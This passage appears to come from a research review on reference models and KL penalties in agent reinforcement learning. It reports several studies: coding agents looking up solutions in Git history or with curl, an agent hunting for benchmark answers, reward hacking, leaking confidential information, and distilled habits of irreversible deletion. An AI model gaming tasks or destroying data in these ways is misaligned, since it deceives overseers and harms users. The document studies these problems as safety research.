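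| Study | Starting model | Task and maximum length | KL penalty | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | Mathematics, 20,480 tokens | Removed | Accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models | Mathematics with Python | Removed | Accuracy |
| Zou and colleagues | Several, including Qwen3-30B | Web research and other tasks of many turns | Weight of zero | Accuracy |
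| Auzina and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, after practice games | Dialogue, 20 questions | Compared with and without | Success on training words |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | Tool calls, 30 turns | 0.0001 | Task success and valid format |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, after training on 27,000 demonstrations | Web research, 75 tool turns | Kept | Task success and training stability |

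All six studies measured whether the agent succeeded or whether training remained stable. None counted destructive or unauthorized actions, so an ablation that finds no difference in success is little evidence about safety.

Tang and colleagues' results also show that moving closer to a better model doesn't always improve an agent. Early in training, a larger model scored the tokens in the agent's failed attempts, and the agent learned to favour those to which the larger model gave a higher probability. When a test continued this for ten steps, performance eventually fell even though the measured gap between the two models was still narrowing. Tang and colleagues therefore ended this phase after five steps in the main run.

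### References that move with the policy

Some methods include a KL penalty but update the reference during training. Dong and colleagues' algorithm for tool use replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each iteration. The penalty then limits how much the policy can change in one iteration, but not how far it can eventually move from the original model.

Suppose an action has a probability of about one in a million, and training doubles it in each of 19 iterations until it reaches about one half. The final policy then diverges from the original model by about 6.2 nats. If the reference is instead updated to the current policy before each iteration, the 19 separate divergences add up to only about 0.25 nats, because doubling a tiny probability adds very little divergence.

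Clipping, which most of these methods use, has the same limitation. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion before the model generates a new batch of answers. With the common limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28 percent because the lower one made it too hard for unlikely tokens to become common, whereas a safety reference is supposed to keep rare actions rare. At 28 percent per round, a token could go from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 rounds.

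Zou and colleagues set an explicit target for each turn, with a bound on the average per-token probability ratio between the new policy and the one that generated the data. If that bound were 1.5, a 20-token command could become about 3,300 times as likely after a single batch.

### When tool calls fall apart

A reference can also preserve a model's existing skills during training. Hao and colleagues studied what happens when reinforcement learning destroys a model's ability to write a valid tool call. They trained two small models on 300 tasks that each required several tool calls, and rewarded them only if the final state and the sequence of calls were both correct.

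Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 3.5 percent before training to zero afterwards, and its divergence from the reference rose sharply. The problem began when the model misplaced control tokens, the special markers that show where a tool call begins or where the model's turn ends. Eventually, it wrote little except a marker opening a tool call, followed immediately by the one ending its turn. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 12.5 to 1.5 percent.

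The KL penalty was too weak to matter much. If the reference gives this broken output a probability of one in a million, producing it in all 30 turns would add about 414 nats of divergence. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty would be only 0.04, compared with a reward of 1 for success. The study doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the collapse.

The collapsed Qwen2.5 model kept its knowledge of tools. On another benchmark, it scored zero when it had to use its usual tool-call format, compared with 31.6 percent for the untrained model. With the benchmark's own format, it scored 24.8 percent, almost the same as the untrained model's 26 percent. These control tokens are part of a model's chat format, not ordinary web writing, so a prior learned from web text alone would be little help in predicting where they belong.

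Supervised training on correct tool calls before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5, which finished at 17.3 percent. Most of that gain came from the supervised training, which reached 16.8 percent alone. Qwen3 did better at first after the same preparation but still ended at zero. The researchers attribute this to a format mismatch, because they gave Qwen3 an empty placeholder for its reasoning during reinforcement learning but not in the supervised examples. A comparison of runs with and without the placeholder supports this explanation.

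Alternating reinforcement learning with training on correct solutions to tasks the model had failed worked better, and the two models reached 20 and 23.3 percent. These solutions act as a second reference made of tool calls. Training on them also penalizes a model for giving too little probability to correct calls, which is what happens in a collapse. The usual KL penalty doesn't penalize this separately.

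But the supervised models came to depend on the format of their examples. After supervised training, Qwen2.5 scored zero with the other benchmark's format, whether or not reinforcement learning followed. A reference made from one system's tool calls may be equally unreliable with another system's format.

*SimpleTIR* (2025) traces a related instability to tool output, which is fed back into the model's input and can look very different from the text the model learned from. In the paper's example, the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote in its first turn, but passages with very low probabilities appeared in the second and third. Single-turn training was stable, but multi-turn training collapsed, with sudden spikes in the size of the updates. SimpleTIR improves stability by filtering out some trajectories before the model learns from them.

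If a tool's output makes the policy uncertain, it may well do the same to a reference that descends from the same base model. Some methods deliberately explore more at these points. Dong and colleagues' algorithm samples more alternatives where uncertainty rises after a tool's output. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) increases the learning signal for uncertain tokens that follow a tool call. This exploration makes sense for improving performance, but a web-text reference may be least informative at these points.

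### Cheating with ordinary commands

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes how coding agents cheated during training. Instead of fixing a bug, they searched the project's Git history for the official solution, or downloaded the corrected source code with `curl`, `wget`, `pip` or Python's networking libraries. The developers added safeguards to stop this. Programmers use these commands every day, so a reference would probably not rate them as unlikely.

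The earlier audit of base models' coding logs gives a rough idea of how little a KL penalty might discourage such cheating. The audit flagged possible searches for the solution in about 0.07 percent of trajectories, so a policy that always searched would diverge by about 7.3 nats, if nothing else changed. With Hao and colleagues' coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty would be less than a thousandth of the reward for success. With a coefficient 100 times as large, it would still be only about 7 percent of that reward.

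A KL penalty didn't prevent a similar attempt to look up the answer in Tang and colleagues' training run. The agent had to identify a hotel from a picture and count the red life rings beside its pool in another photograph. After 29 tool calls, it searched for the first picture's web address, and the results included a paper about BrowseComp-V³, a public benchmark. It then visited pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and datasets, saying it wanted to find the question and retrieve the answer. It went back to looking for the hotel in its last two calls and answered correctly. The researchers blocked benchmark repositories and public answer pages in their formal evaluation, but this happened during training. One trajectory can't show how common the behaviour was or whether the penalty reduced it. Each call was an ordinary search or page visit, suspicious only because of its purpose.

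*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested how a KL penalty affects reward hacking in a simplified setting where a grader accepts some wrong answers. In one condition, training without the penalty reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points compared with the base model. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 eliminated this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty pulled the model back towards the base model's mixture of honest and dishonest solutions. In other conditions, training without a penalty greatly increased hacking, so returning to the base model's mixture would be an improvement. The penalty's value therefore depends on whether the reference model hacks less than the policy would after training without it. Researchers would have to measure both hacking rates for tool-using agents.

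### References learned from human play

Researchers working on games have used references learned from people's actions, and in some experiments the reference made a large difference. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. Online videos of the game show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, whereas written tutorials give the commands but usually omit the computer's output.

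To fill the gap, the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. A model trained on these recordings learned to infer a player's actions from video. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online footage, then trained another model to predict a player's next action from what had appeared on the screen so far.

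The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and requires a long series of intermediate items. A KL penalty kept the agent close to the model trained on human play. Without the penalty, the agent learned to make only early items such as planks and crafting tables. They think it forgot later skills while learning the first ones because those later skills weren't yet earning a reward. With the penalty, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute episodes. An agent that began with no knowledge of human play earned almost no reward.

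This may explain why the penalty mattered in Minecraft but not in Twenty Questions. The Minecraft reference contained skills that the agent would need later and could easily lose before then. In Twenty Questions, the agent needed much the same skill throughout and could earn reward from the start.

In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, a human reference had a different purpose. Players move simultaneously and must predict and cooperate with others to succeed. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent entirely through self-play in a version without messages between players. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

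*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines the expected value of each move with its probability under a model of human play. The resulting policy has the same form as the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty, with the move's expected value as the reward. In Diplomacy, the method predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. In chess and Go, a related method predicted human moves more accurately than imitation did and also played better.

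Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used this kind of penalty throughout self-play training (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). They entered two agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a statistical measure of skill.

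The records in these projects had several advantages over web text. They paired each action with the situation where a player chose it, and they continued through the consequences, including mistakes and recoveries. The agents also used the same controls or moves as the people they learned from, so the reference didn't have to translate advice into a new format. How often an action appeared in the records depended on how often people took it, rather than how often they wrote about it. This was less true of the Minecraft records, because people choose which videos to publish and a model had inferred most of the actions.

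Diplomacy also has the advantage that every player can see the complete position, so a record of the board and the moves leaves out much less than a server's command log does.

In the Minecraft project, a modest number of complete recordings made a much larger incomplete collection useful. Researchers could try to improve web text the same way, by recording people working in real terminals and then training a model to infer the output missing from tutorials. They would need to check the inferred output against real systems, because a plausible error message can still be wrong.

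The Minecraft experiment measured progress through the game, and the Diplomacy experiments measured strength and similarity to human moves, so these results don't show that human play is a safe reference. Players can also take risks that a server administrator wouldn't, because they can start another game after a disaster. A comparable reference for server work would have to come from people whose mistakes could destroy real data.

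## What changes when the reference is a model tuned on agent traces

Recorded games worked well as references partly because they showed players acting in the same setting as the agent. For language agents, the rough equivalent is agent traces, the saved trajectories of earlier agents. Developers train a model further on these traces and often use the resulting agent-tuned checkpoint as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for any KL penalty.

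Reinforcement learning can make successful actions more common only if the model sometimes succeeds, and five of the six base models that Yu and colleagues tested solved nothing from the problem statement alone. A tuned checkpoint also lets a policy do its task while staying close to the reference. With a base model as the reference, writing 30 well-formed tool calls could take about 90 nats of divergence. If a tuned checkpoint writes a valid call 99 times in 100, a policy that always writes one diverges by only 0.01 nats per call, or 0.3 nats in all. The developer could then set a total budget of 1 nat, which would limit a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference to a probability of about 10 percent, whereas a budget of 90 nats would allow that harm every time.

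The calculation assumes that the tuned checkpoint does harm as rarely as the base model did. Whether that is true depends on what the traces contain and who produced them.

### An open recipe for trace data

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia describe how they built such data in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Their mid-training mixture is mainly ordinary software material, such as whole code repositories and pull requests (proposed code changes), and 10 percent of it is agent traces. The trace collection has about 39 billion tokens, over one million trajectories and 30 million tool calls, from more than ten harnesses, including OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code. In an early snapshot, the two most common tools were both versions of the bash shell and accounted for 39 percent of calls. About 17 percent of the trajectories had a single assistant turn, and 14 percent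 had more than 50.

Agent traces include the command output that tutorials usually leave out. The model reads this output but is trained to predict only the agent's turns. When researchers also trained it to predict tool output, its later success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8 to 27.5 percent. Excluding the output from the training target therefore helps performance, but it gives the model no direct practice at predicting what a command will do. For example, the model can learn that agents often run `rm` after `du` without learning to predict what `rm` will delete.

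To measure what the traces added, Singhal and colleagues trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without traces. They then gave both copies and the original model the same supervised training on agent tasks.

| Mid-training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified, average of six harnesses |
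|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 48.1% |
| Mixture without traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% | 49.9% |
| Full mixture | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the traces, and it was largest when the researchers tested the models in several harnesses. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Mid-training also raised the probability of actions that had worked for other agents. After a longer run of 500 billion tokens, the score on decisive steps fell from 0.171 to 0.140 bits per byte, which makes a typical 500-byte output about 46,000 times as likely. But Singhal and colleagues found that this score did not track later results closely enough to help them choose between recipes, which is a reason for caution about the strong correlation Yu and colleagues found.

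In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI Team describes pretraining base models with and without agent data, then giving them the same short supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The model pretrained with agent data was more stable during reinforcement learning and reached a higher level of performance. The team gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't mention any effect on harmful actions. It does give figures for a final pretraining stage that combined reasoning and agent data. After identical supervised training, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 31.0 percent without that stage and 54.2 percent with it. Qin and colleagues saw a similar jump when they introduced trajectories, but in both cases something else changed at the same time.

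### What the filters remove

Singhal and colleagues filtered out trajectories in which the agent found the official solution in the Git history or on the internet. They also removed unfinished runs, malformed tool calls and loops in which the agent kept inspecting the same files. Programmers routinely search a project's history, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the agent is supposed to solve the problem itself. By filtering out this cheating, the developers added a judgement about acceptable conduct that a web-text prior doesn't contain.

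The filters removed 8,935 trajectories from the snapshot, or about 1 percent. Of these, 6,960 were unfinished, 1,959 were loops that ended in failure, and the other 16 were removed for all other reasons combined, including leaked solutions. The snapshot would have contained about 600 runs with possible cheating if the rate had matched that in the earlier audit of base models. An earlier step may have already removed most of them, or the agents that produced the traces may have cheated less often, but the filter may also have missed some.

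Singhal and colleagues list no filter for runs in which the agent destroyed data or acted without permission. Removing unfinished runs may even discard some good conduct. If an agent stopped to ask a question and nobody answered, its run could look unfinished, and a model trained on the remaining traces would learn to stop and ask less often.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy, describes similar choices. Its developers ran terminal tasks in isolated containers and checked the results with a program. In one collection, 15,748 of 22,309 trajectories passed. This check shows that the agent completed the task, but not whether it also did something it shouldn't have. The developers also removed excessive refusals from their general supervised data, which is another judgement about conduct and makes the model more willing to act.

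### Whose behaviour the traces record

The case for a human reference depends on people rarely doing certain harmful things, but models produced most of these traces. Singhal and colleagues reserved their best trajectories for supervised training and used the rest, including some from earlier teacher models, for mid-training. GLM-5.2, another developer's model, generated most of the approximately 430,000 supervised trajectories. A checkpoint trained on this data imitates GLM-5.2 on a particular set of tasks, so it would resemble a careful administrator only to the extent that GLM-5.2 does.

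Yandex used the GEM method to turn written procedures into traces, generated others in synthetic environments where an agent edits database records, and reused traces from its own reinforcement learning runs. The reinforcement learning traces are risky for a safety reference, because if an earlier agent learned to exploit its reward and the filters missed it, the exploit will count as normal under the next reference. The effect is similar to moving the reference during training, except that it builds up from one model to the next.

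Researchers have also recorded people using computers. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a tool that runs in the background on annotators' own machines and captures the screen, mouse and keyboard. *OpenCUA* pairs each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on a button would reveal where to click. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses 22,625 tasks from the resulting dataset, AgentNet. About 12,000 are on Windows, with 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu.

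*CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 55 hours of expert recordings, covering 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. *ScaleCUA* (2025) combines expert demonstrations with automated exploration, in which a program works through the available screens without a goal. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used much the same approach as the Minecraft project to turn internet videos of people using computers into more than 53,000 trajectories.

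These recordings are a better basis for claims about human behaviour, but they have gaps. They mostly show people clicking through graphical programs, whereas many agents write shell commands or call web services. The tasks in *CUA-Suite* last about 20 seconds on average, which leaves little time to check whether a database is still in use. Annotators at their own computers have a reason to protect their files, but they have permission to do almost anything there, so their recordings will contain few cases of someone declining to act because the data belonged to somebody else.

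### Harmless tasks and harmful requests

Training can make a model more dangerous even when every task in the data is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or programming, then tested each model on benign tasks and on harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing. The table gives rates before and after training.

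| Model and type of task | Benign tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

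Some of the extra harm comes from greater skill. Of 63 harmful web tasks, Llama refused 20, completed 15 and failed at 28 before training. Afterwards, it refused 5, completed 39 and failed at 19. If it had still refused 20 but completed the others at its new rate for tasks it didn't refuse, it would have completed about 29. By this estimate, 14 of the 24 additional completions came from skill and 10 from fewer refusals. Qwen refused more often after training, yet completed four times as many harmful tasks.

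Greater skill doesn't fully explain the rise in harmful completions, because Llama's rose by 23 points while its success on benign coding tasks didn't change. But the web results show that an untuned model can seem fairly safe because it is bad at finishing tasks. A policy held close to such a model gets the same protection, and loses it when the developer switches to a more capable reference.

Written guidance can have a similar effect without any training. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reusable skills for harmless tasks made agents take more unsafe actions when the request was harmful. The effect appeared with five models on three benchmarks, and expert-curated skills also caused it. Guidance from a trustworthy person can explain how to do something well without settling whether a particular user should be allowed to do it. Checking each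 proposed action before executing it reduced the violations and kept the useful gains.

Hahm and colleagues found that the first few words of a response strongly influenced whether the model refused. Before the training, every one of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to words that begin an action. Forcing each response to begin with "I can't" made it refuse all the harmful web tasks, but also reduced its success on benign web tasks from 22.4 to 10.3 percent.

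Their method, PING, searches for a better opening for the agent's responses. In each round, a language model proposes five openings, and the program scores each by how many harmful tasks the agent refuses and how many benign tasks it completes. The best openings guide the next round, and after 20 rounds the program keeps the one with the highest combined score. Where outsiders can't write the start of a model's response, the researchers added text to the user's prompt instead. On average, refusals rose by 68 points on web tasks and 45 points on coding tasks, while benign success fell by only 1.8 points. But Llama still refused only 35.6 percent of harmful coding tasks, and although Gemini refused 69.5 percent, its success on benign coding tasks fell by about 5 points.

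PING changes how a developer runs the checkpoint but not its weights, so anyone who uses the checkpoint as a reference without PING's opening will get the original probabilities. Better refusals also do little to prevent incidents like the lost course platform, where the request was legitimate.

### Habits that survive filtering

Developers can try to make traces safer by deleting the harmful steps. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. Dixit used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent does ordinary work but also takes a harmful step, such as killing another agent's process, and then to make a second dataset by removing the harmful steps. The comparison data were trajectories written by Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that were benign from the start, and ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use. The test was a fictional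 dilemma from Anthropic's set, in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Benign traces written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Benign traces written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Traces with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Traces with harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful disposition was spread through whole trajectories, possibly in the choice of words or the order of calls. The filter may also have contributed to this result by removing some careful behaviour. Gemini was instructed to delete the agent's checks of its own permissions, along with steps that killed processes or freed up resources. Filtering out only the harmful steps would help separate these explanations.

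Misconduct also rose after training on benign traces, though the size of the increase depended on which data Dixit used. The effect was narrow, since the trained models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests. The leak test used a single prompt, so a different wording might change the rates. Scores on broader safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts for all the trained models, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the large differences in leaking.

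Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a habit closer to the disk-space example. They trained a teacher model on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer, then had it generate 400 trajectories for safe tasks such as listing directories. A strict filter discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "clean" or "prune". They then trained a student model on the rest, so its training data contained no destructive actions.

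The researchers then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or choose a milder action. The student chose deletion first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. In a simulation that executed the calls and let the agent investigate first, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model. Part of the effect in the single-turn test came simply from training on traces in this format, because it also appeared with a control teacher that had learned to use reversible tools. That part disappeared when agents could investigate, but the tendency to delete remained.

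The size of the effect was unpredictable, with the single-turn rate ranging from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs. Dang and colleagues gave their teacher the habit on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often real teachers pass on something similar. It does show that a developer can read every trace, find no deletions and still end up with a reference that deletes too readily. If the reference destroys something in 33.9 percent of episodes, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is guaranteed only to keep that rate to at most 68 percent.

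### A safety-tuned checkpoint as the reference

Hahm, Dixit, Dang and their colleagues tested the tuned models but did not use them as references in later training. Plaut (2026) did, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs while a parameter β controls how far it can move from a reference. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user with an almost full disk asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important ones.

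All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut then trained four models for safety, which made them much safer, and trained them again for helpfulness with the safety-trained versions as references. Compared with models trained only for helpfulness, these models kept an average of 84 percent of the safety advantage.

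Plaut argues that the tuned reference doesn't explain this result, even though the result looks like evidence for using one. The first round used the same β and still moved the models a long way from their references. When Plaut reversed the order of the rounds, the second round erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness, even though its reference was the helpful model. A more direct test would start from the safety-trained model but use the original, unsafe model as the reference. Plaut didn't run this test and couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective.

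Safety training can also remove the skills that make a tuned checkpoint useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a dataset of safe agent behaviour, lowered its score on multi-turn tool calls from 64 to 17 percent. AgentAlign's creators had found little loss, but they used easier tasks. If the reference rarely completes a legitimate call, the policy again has to move far from it to do any work.

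### What would justify trusting a tuned checkpoint

A tuned checkpoint covers the actions an agent needs much better than a web-text prior does. It also completes tasks more often, so an occupancy penalty would be less likely to penalize success as unfamiliar. But the developer can no longer assume that the reference behaves like people, and has to test how it behaves.

Some of that testing is easier with a tuned model because it is more competent. If a base model gets stuck on the second step, testers learn little about the harm it might do on the twentieth, but a tuned model can attempt whole tasks in a copy of the real system. Nvidia's collection already contains over a million trajectories, so a large developer could produce the roughly 300,000 trials needed to establish a very low rate of harm. Judging whether each run did any harm would be harder.

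The trials should include the paired test suggested earlier for base models, in which only the contents of a large directory differ. A tuned checkpoint can investigate, so developers could also check whether it finds out what the directory holds before acting, and whether it stops to ask when no tool can answer the question. Developers should repeat the tests with unfamiliar tools and in every harness they plan to use, since a checkpoint may be careful only in formats it has seen.

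They would also need records of which model or person produced each trace and under what instructions. Inspecting the finished data can't replace those records, since Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tool names and Dang and colleagues' filter removed every explicit deletion.

The most direct evidence would come from training the same agent on the same flawed reward with a tuned reference, a base-model reference or no reference, then counting destructive and unauthorized actions as well as completed tasks. The recent open recipes don't provide this comparison. Singhal and colleagues' short reinforcement learning run had no KL penalty towards a reference. *ZGCM-1* tried one, but to keep long responses stable while training on mathematics, code and general tasks.
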